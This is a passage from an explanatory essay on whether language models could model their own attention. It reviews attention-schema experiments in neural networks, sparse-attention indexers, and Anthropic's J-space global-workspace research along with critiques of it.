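where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose a story is about to state that a woman absorbed in a letter heard nothing, and that the spotlight lets the network raise the probability of the right word from 0.2 to 0.4. Its loss falls from 1.61 to 0.92. The improvement would be the same whatever the network's heads were doing, as long as the probabilities were the same. Training therefore strengthens the spotlight because it helps to predict what people write, and what people write depends on human attention. So the spotlight has the function of representing human attention, or perhaps the wording, and not the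 network's.

One reply draws on Williams. The network as a whole predicts text, but a part of it can help by representing something else. For instance, a network might represent the true capitals of countries and then adjust its answer to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. Similarly, a network might predict text better if it controlled its own attention better, and a spotlight model that matched its attention might help it do so. Next-token training doesn't rule this out, but it is an extra hypothesis, whereas almost any novel shows why representing human attention would help predict text.

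Later training can also change the network's task. Many developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answers those people prefer. Williams argues that this changes what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and most people hadn't heard, a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", since that is what most people would write. A model trained to give true answers would fail if it gave the same answer.

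This reply works well for geography but less well for attention. Raters can look up the capital of Poland, but they can't see which contract had more influence inside the network, so they can't directly reward an accurate statement about it. They are likely to prefer whatever sounds natural, which again favours the human description of attention. Training on tasks with checkable results is more promising, because the network's attention can affect the score without anyone observing it. If a spotlight that matched the network's attention led to more correct answers, training would strengthen it.

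Use after training is a weaker source of new functions. In most deployed language models, the weights stay fixed while people use them, so success in one conversation cannot reinforce anything for the next. The model can adapt within a conversation, but it loses that adaptation once the text is gone. On Shea's account, a new function requires either a process that preserves what works or a designer who builds the system to perform that function.

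### Feathered hats

The body schema seems to show that a model can take on something evolution did not shape it to represent. Graziano and Webb mention women who wore feathered hats and came to avoid knocking the feathers, as if their body schema had grown to include the hat. The neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes made this observation in 1911. If a model of the body can extend to a hat, a model of human attention might extend to a transformer.

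Experiments with tools support the observation. In 1996 Atsushi Iriki and colleagues trained macaques to pull in food with a rake. Some neurons that had responded to objects near the hand began responding to those near the rake too, but only when the monkeys were using it, not just holding it. Critics have suggested that the monkeys were attending to the end of the rake, which could explain part of the effect. In 2009 Lucilla Cardinali and colleagues had people pick things up with a long mechanical grabber. Afterwards they reached with their bare hands as though their arms had become longer, and judged touches on the elbow and fingertip to be further apart.

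These cases show that a model's target can include things that had no part in its origin. But the body schema may not have acquired a new function. Cummins holds that an intender's function and the current state of the world together determine its target. If the body schema's function is to represent whatever currently moves with the body, a hat becomes part of its target as soon as the wearer puts it on, without any change in function.

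The spotlight could have a similarly general function, such as representing the attention of whoever is producing the text. That is usually a person, but when the network writes a reply, it is the network, so the spotlight's target would become the network's own attention without further training. This argument depends on a description of the function that training may not support. In human writing, "the attention of whoever is producing the text" and "the attention of the person the text presents as its author" nearly always refer to the same thing, so training on that writing gives no reason to prefer one description to the other, which is another form of the disjunction problem. The descriptions differ when a language model replies, because the text presents a helpful assistant who reads one contract and then the next, while the network may be drawing on both throughout.

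To model the network, the spotlight would need information about what the attention heads were drawing on, and mistakes about that would have to worsen the network's performance. A person's sense of where their hat is meets similar conditions. The hat moves with the head, the wearer can see or feel where it is, and misjudging a doorway bends the feathers. Graziano describes the arm schema as "anchored to reality" in this way, with a specific purpose. Training on long tasks could meet both conditions for the spotlight. A network might repeatedly fail because an outdated draft of a contract was still influencing its work. If a spotlight that registered the draft's influence allowed later layers to suppress it, and the network's score improved as a result, then the network's own attention would be one of the things the spotlight modeled, even if the network had first learned about attention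 from novels.

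## What do attention schemas look like when they are built into neural networks?

Several research groups have built attention schemas into neural networks. There is little doubt that these schemas model the network's own attention, because the designers either gave the network a display of that attention or trained part of the network to predict it. The experiments show how much a network gains from such a model and what form the model can take, but they provide less evidence about whether a network could use a model of attention learned from people.

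### An agent whose attention is a spotlight

In the best-known experiment, a spotlight model fits perfectly because the attention it represents is a movable spotlight. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small network to play a catching game on a 10-by-10-pixel grid. A ball falls from the top row to the bottom in ten steps, changing direction at an unpredictable point, and the network moves a paddle to catch it. Random noise covers the grid except for a 3-by-3-pixel square, the network's attention, which the network can move one step at a time. The network gains half a point for each step the square contains the ball and loses half a point for each step it doesn't. It also gains two points for catching the ball and loses two for missing it.

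The attention schema is a second grid, which the network receives as extra input. It shows where the clear square is but contains no information about the ball. It also doesn't show what the square does, so the network has to learn from experience that the ball is easier to see inside the square. Wilterson and Graziano call the grid the descriptive part of the schema and what the network learns about the effects of attention the predictive part.

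After 150,000 training games, the networks scored about 3.5 out of 5 points for keeping their attention on the ball and about 0.8 out of 2 for catching it. Both scores fell sharply when the researchers blanked the second grid in trained networks, but this shows only that the networks had come to rely on the grid. A better test used networks that never had the grid. After the same amount of training, their attention score was only about 0.4.

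Wilterson and Graziano point out that these networks could in principle have inferred where their attention was, since a clear patch stands out in a noisy grid. They also accept that a larger network, or one trained for longer, might have succeeded without the schema. The experiment therefore shows that an explicit model made learning much easier for one small network, but it doesn't show that controlling attention requires such a model.

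In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) changed the game so that the agent had to make its own schema. The second grid now contained a square that the agent could move independently of its attention, and the agent earned no points for making the two match. The researchers also removed the agent's memory of earlier steps and shortened the list of possible moves.

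| Agent's extra square | Tracking the ball (maximum 4) | Catching the ball (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved as the agent had learned to move it | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Always an exact copy of its attention | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Moved at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Absent from the start | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent used the extra square, and the square came to carry information about the agent's attention. A separate network could identify the exact position of the agent's attention from the square alone 61 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when the square moved at random. The 40 percent figure is well above the 1.6 percent expected from guessing because the square and the attention start each game in the same place and both move down one row per step. Accuracy was 60 percent from the noisy grid alone and 81 percent from the grid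 and the square together.

An agent with this partial schema did as well as one with an exact copy, which is good evidence that a schema can be inexact without making control worse, at least when other information fills the gaps. The schema mattered most at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the clear square was black, the agent could easily see where its attention was, and moving the extra square at random hardly affected its score. So a schema is most useful to a controller that can't easily infer where its attention is from its other input.

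However, Piefke and colleagues fixed the form of the schema by giving the agent a square the same size as its attention, so it could only develop a spotlight schema. Attention in both experiments is also a single square, so neither experiment can show whether a spotlight is a useful model of attention with many foci.

### Schemas for transformer attention

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, worked with attention of the kind that transformers use. Each of their agents had an attention layer with several heads, and the researchers compared five ways of combining it with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. In the version based on attention schema theory, the recurrent network learned to predict the attention layer's output. It also produced a mask of ones and zeros that could switch off individual attention scores:

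new score = old score × mask

The agents played cooperative games, such as avoiding ghosts when each agent could see only part of the scene. The version with the schema did best over ten training runs, but Liu and colleagues call its advantages marginal and the results preliminary.

Two details make it less clear that an attention schema caused the gain. First, the recurrent network predicted the attention layer's output, which blends the information the heads have copied. By Graziano's standard, that is closer to a model of the attended things than to a model of attention. Second, one of the best variants passed the prediction straight to the part of the agent that chooses actions. According to Liu and colleagues, only the version that masks the scores controls attention itself, so the gain may not depend on better control of attention.

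Farrell and colleagues adapted this design to a transformer block with six heads and trained it to sort pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks. The networks with a schema also had to predict their own final attention, after the mask:

loss = 0.95 × sorting loss + 0.05 × prediction loss

The schema did not make the networks better at sorting pictures. Farrell and colleagues then tested whether it helped networks judge one another's attention, using a task modelled on the one in which people distinguished real gaze paths from scrambled ones. A sender network sorted pictures while the researchers saved the attention scores from three of its heads. A receiver network then learned to distinguish these scores from shuffled ones, a task on which guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

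| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the receiver a schema added about ten points when the sender also had one, but less than two points (roughly one standard error) when the sender did not. The sender's schema had a much larger effect. Farrell and colleagues suggest that learning to predict its own attention makes a network's attention more regular, and so easier for other networks to recognise.

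The mask is another possible explanation. For senders with a schema, the researchers saved the attention scores after the mask had set some to zero. Senders without a schema had no mask. A pattern of zeros might be easy to tell from a shuffled version, whether or not the sender had learned to predict anything. Farrell and colleagues checked that the schema gave no general advantage in learning a second picture-sorting task. But to separate prediction from masking, they would need a network with the mask but no training in predicting its attention.

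In Farrell and colleagues' last experiment, pairs of networks took turns painting an image. Both earned points for newly painted pixels and lost points when they chose the same ones, and neither could see its partner's current choice. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without a schema 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually painted more pixels while its partner continued to paint few. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the network with the schema had become easier to predict. This result is more relevant to cooperation than the judging task was, but the same uncertainty about the mask remains.

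In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) put a schema inside the transformer's attention calculation. Their module takes the scores that a layer computes from its queries and keys, before softmax turns them into weights. It compresses the scores, replaces the result with the closest entries in a learned list of codes, and reconstructs scores from those entries. The layer then adds the reconstruction to the original scores. The network learns to keep the reconstruction close to the original scores as well as to perform its task.

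This schema simplifies attention because its list of codes is finite, so the module must use the same codes for somewhat different patterns of attention. The codes do not have to describe a single focus. Saxena and colleagues found that a network used different codes for photographs of objects and photographs of house numbers (p = 0.005), but found no significant differences across eight tasks that involved diagnosing eye diseases from similar pictures.

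The gains varied widely. When one network had to answer either of two questions about patterns of dots, the module raised its accuracy from 78.7 to 96.7 percent. On the eye diseases, accuracy was 83.44 percent without the module and 83.46 percent with it. In DistilBERT, a small language model, the researchers added the module only to the last layer, because adding it to every layer would have disrupted what the model had already learned. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 58.7 to 62.4 percent, but the change on a test of sentence similarity was not significant. The module made networks less accurate on one dataset when the pictures were altered with one type of deliberately misleading change. Saxena and colleagues compared their networks with transformers that lacked the module, so some of the benefit could come from the extra computation rather than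 from modelling attention.

These experiments suggest that a model of transformer attention can be useful, which fits Farrell and colleagues' argument that how selection works should not matter. But the designers trained each model on the network's own attention or its output, and none had to be a spotlight. One predicts a blended vector, another predicts the attention left after a mask, and the third rebuilds scores from a list of codes.

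### Indexers in large language models

Developers of large language models have built something similar to save computation, though they don't call it an attention schema. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a small component called a lightning indexer, which scores every earlier token before the main attention heads run. The heads can then attend only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, in texts of up to about 128,000 tokens.

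DeepSeek-AI first trained the indexer to imitate the model's existing attention. For each token, it added up the attention weights from all the heads and scaled the totals so that they summed to one. This gave a target distribution *p*. The indexer's scores *I*, passed through softmax, give its own distribution, and training reduces the difference between the two:

loss = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ softmax(Iₜ))

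KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions match and grows as they move apart.

In the earlier example, where three heads favour "Maria" and one favours "Tom", such a target doesn't include which head favours which. An indexer that could keep only one token would keep "Maria", and the fourth head could no longer attend to "Tom". The indexer would keep "Maria" even if it were an attention sink with little influence, because the target is based on attention weight. Keeping 2,048 tokens makes both problems much less serious. DeepSeek-AI reports no substantial loss of performance compared with its previous model, which used full attention.

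An indexer has several features Graziano expects of an attention schema. It is simpler than the attention it models, changes with each token, and helps control what the network attends to. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that this kind of indexer typically has half as many heads as the main attention and that its heads are also smaller. But an indexer is at most the part of a schema that a controller needs for its next step. Its scores contain nothing about how attention will affect later processing or how long it will last, and the design does not make them available to the rest of the network for other purposes, such as reporting what the network is attending to.

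Summing over the heads produces one ranking of tokens, which is the closest any of these transformer designs comes to an overall focus. That focus still includes 2,048 tokens, and a network with many layers can have many such rankings, because the indexer belongs to an attention layer. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes an indexer with a separate target for each group of heads, instead of one that combines all the heads in a layer, so different groups can select different parts of the text.

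### Can attention come to fit its schema?

A model and its target can become more alike if the model improves or if the target changes. People cannot make their arms simpler to suit their body schema, but training can change almost anything in a neural network.

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, and at the same time to predict the activity of some of their own hidden units. Their loss was

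loss = w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × average of (predicted activity − actual activity)²

where w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each task. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.8 and the network predicts 0.5. Training can remove the error by raising the prediction to 0.8, by lowering the activity to 0.5, or by moving both to some value in between. Premakumar and colleagues note that nothing in the method favours changing one rather than the other.

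The networks that predicted themselves became simpler by two measures. The weights in their final layer were less spread out, and they effectively used fewer parameters, by one estimate. In most cases the effect grew as self-prediction became more important. Accuracy usually stayed about the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little for the film reviews. In the smallest digit networks, a heavy emphasis on self-prediction kept them from learning to classify digits at all.

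These networks had no attention schema, because they predicted hidden activity rather than attention. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a network trained to predict its attention would also make that attention more predictable. If its schema could represent only one focus, the network might reduce its prediction error most easily by concentrating its attention in one place. A spotlight model that was inaccurate at first would then become more accurate because the network had changed to match it.

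For a spotlight model learned from text, this would require training that penalised a mismatch between the spotlight model and the network's attention. Ordinary next-token training has no such penalty. If later training added one, the spotlight model might be harder to change than the attention, because the network would still need it to predict what people write. This is speculation, since Premakumar and colleagues did not train any network with a fixed model of something other than itself.

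Attention can also come to fit a schema more closely because the schema controls it. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the indexer's training signal cannot change the rest of the network, so the network can't reduce the indexer's error the way Premakumar and colleagues' networks could. But once the indexer starts selecting tokens, the heads can attend only to those tokens. DeepSeek-AI trained the model under this restriction on another 944 billion tokens, which allowed it to adapt to the indexer's selections.

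A language model's written statements about its attention can be used to restrict that attention. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, divided long documents into numbered chunks of about 2,000 tokens and asked existing language models to write down which chunk they were focusing on. A separate program read these statements and blocked the other chunks from the layers that can normally attend to the whole document. The question, the instructions and the reply so far always stayed available. The model could also write that it needed the whole document, or none of it.

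On 15 tasks, the restriction reduced the total number of tokens attended to by 46 percent in Gemma, a 31-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. In Qwen, which has 27 billion parameters, the total fell by 20 percent and accuracy by 2.1 points. Ho and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method, and describe six others on which it lowered accuracy or did not reduce the number of tokens attended to. Much smaller versions of both models did considerably worse.

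Describing attention as a focus that moves from one chunk to another can therefore work as a way to control a transformer, even without special training. But the description is accurate because the program enforces it. It is an instruction about where to attend next, and the model can write it without any information about its current attention. In one case, Gemma wrote that it would use none of the document and then labelled all 50 hotel reviews in it, although it could attend to only the ends of two. A model that kept track of what it could attend to should not have made that mistake. Gemma later went back and labelled the reviews properly, but its final answer was still wrong.

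### Moving beyond the spotlight

Normandale and colleagues propose a schema of changing priorities instead of a spotlight, drawing on philosophers who treat attention as a way of organising the whole mind. Christopher Mole describes attention as a way of thinking and perceiving in which a person's mental resources work in unison. For Sebastian Watzl, attention puts some things at the centre of the mind and others at the edge. Such a schema could represent a language model as drawing mainly on one contract, partly on another and hardly at all on an old draft. It would suit a transformer better than a strict spotlight, and it would also be close to the softer way everyday writing describes attention.

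One proposed test of a candidate schema is to perturb it. Researchers would look for a variable in a language model that seems to represent its attention, alter it, and see whether the model's priorities and reports both shift. For example, if the model were reading two contracts and researchers moved the variable from the first to the second, the model should draw more on the second contract and report attending to it. A model whose reports merely followed the usual wording of its training text probably would not change in both ways.

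Both halves of the test are necessary. Blanking the grid in Wilterson and Graziano's agent changed what the agent attended to, but it cannot report anything. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) makes a related point about attention schema theory: evidence that a model of attention helps with control does not yet show that the same information underlies people's judgements that they are aware of something.

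The test could also give a positive result for a variable that is not a schema, such as one that only makes the second contract more prominent in the network's processing. That variable would make the network draw on and write about the contract more, even if the network had no model of its attention. The two-way test would help rule this out, because such a variable need not change when researchers change the routing directly. Researchers could also check whether the perturbation mainly affects what the network writes about its attention or equally affects everything it writes about the contract.

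Normandale and colleagues overstate the existing evidence in places. They write that schemas have consistently improved cooperation, but their examples include experiments by Wilterson and Graziano and by Piefke and colleagues in which a single agent played alone. They also write that attention schemas made Premakumar and colleagues' networks more predictable to others, but those networks did not model attention, and no other network tried to predict them. Premakumar and colleagues only hypothesize a benefit for cooperation.

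### From small networks to language models

In nearly all of these experiments, the designers built a schema into the network's architecture and chose what it would predict. The results can therefore show that a schema helps, but not that a language model develops one from text. Piefke and colleagues came closest to letting a schema emerge, but even they gave their agent a spare square that was aligned with its attention at the start of each game.

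Small networks may also gain more from a schema than large ones do. A language model has far more capacity than a network with three layers of 200 units, and it might learn to control its attention well without an explicit model. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) offers some support for this, although the self-model it studied represented a network's components, not its attention. The network disabled or altered parts of itself, learned to predict the effects, and used the predictions to choose how to reorganise itself. This worked clearly better than ignoring the predictions, but not significantly better than a simpler method that directly used the remembered effects of earlier changes.

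As a control, Tomaszewski also trained a second self-model on the same effects but paired them with the wrong changes. Its average error was 0.074, compared with 0.014 for the correctly trained model, so the accuracy came from real information about the network and not just from an extra component. A similar control would strengthen research on attention schemas by training a schema on mismatched records of a network's attention. This would test whether the gains in Farrell and colleagues' and Saxena and colleagues' networks depend on the schema being right.

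None of the trained schemas began as a model of another agent's attention. Farrell and colleagues' receivers first learned to predict their own attention and then became better at judging the attention of other networks. A spotlight model learned from human text would have to transfer in the opposite direction, from people's attention to the network's own. An experiment could test this by training a network to predict another agent's movable spotlight, then giving the network several attention heads and measuring whether that model helps it control them.

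## Does a language model contain anything like a single focus?

A spotlight describes fairly well the few things that usually dominate a person's behaviour, though it does not describe neurons or attention heads well. It might also describe a language model fairly well if the model's thousands of heads feed a much smaller set of representations.

The best candidate for a single focus so far is the J-space, the small set of representations that a language model is disposed to put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compare it to the global workspace, an idea Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s. According to global workspace theory, many specialised parts of the brain work in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all those parts can draw on. The workspace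 has very little room, so information competes to get in.

Graziano and colleagues combine global workspace theory with their own attention schema theory in their proposal for a standard model of consciousness. In their account, signals that win the overall competition for attention reach the workspace, and the attention schema is a simplified model of that process. A workspace in a language model would therefore be a good place to look for something that a spotlight could represent.

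### Finding the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that could lead a model to say a particular word at some point, whether or not it was about to say it. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, works on one layer at a time:

1. They run the model on a text and calculate how a small change to the residual stream at one position would change the model's final vectors, at that position and all later ones.
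2. They average these effects over many positions and 1,000 texts.
3. They combine the average with the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vectors into scores for possible next tokens. This gives one direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector, for each token in the model's vocabulary.

In symbols, where h(t) is the residual stream at position t in the chosen layer and W is the matrix that produces the scores:

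J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all texts and all positions with t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The readout ranks every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the words at the top.

Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect that occurs in only one context. Suppose one direction raises the score of "orange" by 1 in one text and has no effect in the other 999, while another raises it by 0.2 in all 1,000. Their averages are 0.001 and 0.2, so the second is much closer to what the J-lens is meant to find.

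One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" ranked high in the readout, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some mixture of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any state of the model. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to states formed by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Most of what the model represents at any moment falls outside the J-space.

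### A small part of the activity with a large influence

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. In the first third or so of its layers, the J-lens readout is mostly noise. From about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model, the readout contains meaningful words that often persist from one token to the next. Gurnee and colleagues call these the workspace layers. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the token that the model is about to produce.

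Researchers estimated how much the J-space contains by rebuilding the model's state from J-lens vectors, adding more until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. In the workspace layers, this typically took about 25 vectors. Together these accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations, beyond what random directions could explain.

In reasoning like that required by the spider question, the J-space has far more influence than that share suggests. For 90 questions of this kind, the researchers built a representation of the unstated concept without using the J-lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part for that of another concept changed the answer accordingly in 61 percent of trials, although this part typically made up only 10 to 15 percent of the representation's variance. Swapping the outside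 part did so in 28 percent of trials, but in only 6 percent when the researchers also kept the concept's J-space contents fixed, so most of the outside part's effect had come through the J-space.

The J-space has much less influence on routine tasks. Language models track how many characters are in a line, which helps them predict where the line will end. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of regular length, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked about the length, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not change where the model broke lines when it continued the passage.

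The task therefore helps determine what enters the J-space, much as a goal can bias attention in the brain. But the character count influenced the model's behaviour whether or not it was in the J-space. If attention includes everything that influences behaviour, the J-space is only part of a language model's attention, though it is the part that matters most for reports and flexible reasoning. Removing its strongest contents across the workspace layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but hardly changed scores on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements.

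### Word lists and changes of topic

The figure of 25 active vectors probably overstates how many separate ideas the J-space contains, because several vectors can represent one idea. To count them more directly, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 comma-separated words. At each comma, they counted a word from the list as present if it was among the top 25 tokens in the J-lens readout of any workspace layer.

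When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had read were present at a time, even as the list grew. These were mostly the most recent words. A single layer contained only one or two, so different layers must have contained different words.

The result was different for related words. After the model had read only "shark", the readout already included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". When the model had read the first few items of a list drawn from one category, the readout contained nearly all 80 words, including ones the model had not yet read and so could not have been remembering. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category, using the vectors for many of its members.

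The researchers also changed the category partway through a list. After eight animals, a single colour was enough for colour words to dominate the readout. In lists with four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed in the J-space throughout its block and mostly disappeared within the first few words of the next. Individual words often stayed long after the model had read them, so the old category disappeared because the new one displaced it, not just because time had passed.

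A spotlight describes this behaviour quite well, since one topic dominates and then another quickly replaces it. Some of the competition comes from the measurement, because a word can enter a top 25 only if another leaves, but this does not explain why unrelated words level off at six. The same general pattern also appeared with other cut-offs.

It is less clear that the old words disappear for lack of room. Once a list has turned from animals to colours, the animals help little in predicting the next word, so they might disappear even if there were plenty of space.

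Another experiment tested more directly whether one content displaces another. The researchers told the model to concentrate on two things at once while it copied an unrelated sentence. The two things were either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and an arithmetic problem, 3² − 2. The researchers measured how often one appeared in the top ten at tokens where the other did. For comparison, they repeated the measurement with the two instructions in separate prompts.

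| What the model had in mind | Both in one prompt | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a sum | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The two concepts barely competed, since they overlapped almost as often as they would have by chance. At one token in the copied sentence, words for fruits and farm animals alternated in the ranking. The sum did compete with the concept. In one example, the fruit appeared at one token and the answer at another. The answer reached the top five in 72 percent of trials, compared with 95 percent when the model had only the sum to do.

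The J-space's limit seems to depend on what the model is doing, with more room for ideas it is only keeping active than for calculations. A spotlight model with a fixed amount of light would predict competition in both cases. People also find it easier to hum a tune while thinking about lunch than while doing arithmetic, but this resemblance doesn't show that the two limits have the same cause.

### Settling on one reading

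In the brain, a competition between signals can end with one interpretation of an ambiguous stimulus suppressing another. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by giving the model a word that was a mixture of two. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended each with a blend of the vectors for two country names:

input = (1 − α) × vector for country B + α × vector for country A

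They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and varied α from 0 to 1. In each layer, they measured how far the model's state had moved from its state for pure B (0) toward its state for pure A (1).

In the early layers, the state followed the mixture fairly closely, so an input that was 60 percent country A would give a value of roughly 0.6. From about the start of the workspace layers, the values were usually close to 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them as α passed a threshold. Even when the researchers chose the most ambiguous mixture for each pair, the model tended to settle on one country in some sentences and the other in the rest. About halfway through the model, this split was already clear in the J-space, while many values in the rest of the model's state were still intermediate.

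This is good evidence that the model selects one reading and largely discards the other. The main measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it also supports the idea that something changes at the layer where the J-lens starts to produce meaningful words. But the two countries were possible meanings of a single word, and a reader can decide that "bank" means a riverbank while still attending to several other things in the sentence. The experiment therefore shows selection between interpretations more clearly than it shows a single focus for the whole text. The rest of the model's state also settles on one country a little later, so this kind of selection is not unique to the J-space.

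### The heads that relay the contents

In a workspace, selected information has to reach the parts of the system that can use it. In a transformer, the residual stream can carry J-space contents to later layers at the same position, but only attention heads can move them to other positions. Gurnee and colleagues searched for heads that specialise in this.

The researchers tested how strongly the value and output matrices of each head in the workspace layers amplify J-lens vectors compared with random directions, and whether a vector is still recognisable after the head has copied it. A head that turned "spider" into something closer to "ladder" would do badly on the second test, however much it amplified the vector. The researchers ranked the heads on each test, scored each head by its worse rank, and selected the best 1 percent. These heads did much better on both tests than heads selected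 in the same way for other kinds of direction.

Switching off the selected heads changed the J-space considerably. In the most affected layers, 67 percent of the top 25 words remained, compared with 86 percent when the researchers switched off the same number of random heads in those layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. The model also became much worse at reporting concepts the researchers had injected into its J-space.

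The contents of the J-space depend disproportionately on a small group of heads. A spotlight schema that tracked those contents could leave out most of the other heads and lose little of what it was meant to represent. The small group relays concepts, but that doesn't mean it selects them. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens vectors interact strongly with the value and output matrices, which determine what heads copy, and more weakly with the query and key matrices, which determine where heads read from. The contents of the J-space therefore seem to have some effect on where the model attends next, but their main connection to the heads is through what the heads copy.

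Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, acknowledges that nobody yet knows what mechanism selects the representations that enter the J-space. Researchers can see the result of a selection and can change it by changing the task, but any comparison with attention has a large gap because the mechanism is unknown.

### Is the J-space a workspace?

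Anthropic invited outside comments on the research, including one from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped turn Baars's theory into a detailed account of the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the discovery a landmark and accept many of the parallels, but have reservations. They exchanged drafts with the Anthropic team, which added experiments partly in response to their questions.

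Dehaene and Naccache's first reservation was about ignition. When people become aware of a stimulus, brain activity rises suddenly about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears and spreads widely. A slightly weaker stimulus produces only local activity that soon fades. Dehaene and Naccache therefore wanted evidence that contents enter the J-space all at once, and suggested showing a model an image at different levels of contrast. The experiment with mixed country names came after their first draft and supplied some of this evidence. But it varied which of two words the model received, whereas they had proposed varying the strength of a single stimulus.

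Dehaene and Naccache were also surprised by the J-space's apparent capacity of 25 active concepts. Most estimates of human working memory are around three or four items, and the two describe the workspace as a bottleneck that limits attention to one representation at a time. They suggest that many of the 25 are facets of the same thing and that the contents are best understood as a single "state of mind". The word lists support this for related words, but less well for unrelated words, since six of those could be present at once.

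Dehaene and Naccache's other reservations are about the workspace's mechanism. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. They think the sequence of layers and the model's reading of its own output might partly make up for this. They also expect the brain to have neurons with long connections that serve the workspace, whereas the J-space shares its units with the model's other processing. These differences matter much less to whether the J-space has a focus than to whether it resembles a human workspace.

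Other critics reject the comparison altogether. In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, Izak Tait argues that a workspace needs separate units that submit information in parallel, compete for a single place and then all receive the winning information. A standard transformer cannot send information back to an earlier layer, and Tait points out that each layer has its own set of J-space contents, with no single J-space above the layers. Tait would call the J-space working memory, which keeps information available while a system processes it.

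Shanahan and Baars complain in *Global Workspace Theory Emerges Unscathed* that people often confuse the global workspace with working memory. The distinction matters for the spotlight model because a working memory might contain a focus without being one. People can keep a phone number, a name and an errand in working memory while concentrating on only one of them. If Tait is right, researchers would need to look for a further selection among the contents of the J-space. Still, the spider experiment shows that the J-space does more than store information, because later steps in the model's reasoning use whatever it contains.

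In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" and criticises its reliance on representations that a model can put into words. The first objection doesn't affect whether a model has a focus, which depends on influence and capacity. The second is more relevant, because the J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and "blackmail" appears in the readout as "black". It might entirely miss a focus on something that has no one-word name.

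Hoel also questions how general the structure is. Axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports that he found no clear division into early, workspace and output layers when he applied Anthropic's code to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But Anthropic notes that Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings in an open-weight model. The J-space is probably not specific to Claude, but the layer boundaries in Sonnet 4.5 and the capacity figures may not apply to other models.

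### What a spotlight would get right

If the spotlight is meant to describe the J-space, leaving out thousands of attention heads no longer counts as an error, just as a description of what is on a stage can leave out the stagehands. The spotlight would correctly imply that only a small part of what the model represents is available for flexible use, that the current task affects which part, and that a new topic can quickly replace an old one.

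A language model has no single focus for the whole text, because each token position has its own J-space contents. After reading 1,000 tokens, the model has 1,000 sets of contents, each spread over many layers. The most natural choice for a single focus is the set at the latest position, since the next token comes from there. But the earlier sets remain available in full, whereas people's earlier thoughts begin to fade when they change the subject, so Gurnee and colleagues expect a model's workspace to change more abruptly than a person's.

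A strict spotlight model would also be wrong when the J-space contains both fruits and farm animals. The looser description of attention in everyday writing would fit this case better, as well as cases where the J-space contains related ideas. Someone thinking about the sea is in some sense also thinking about ships and fish, but people wouldn't usually say that their attention had split into dozens of parts.

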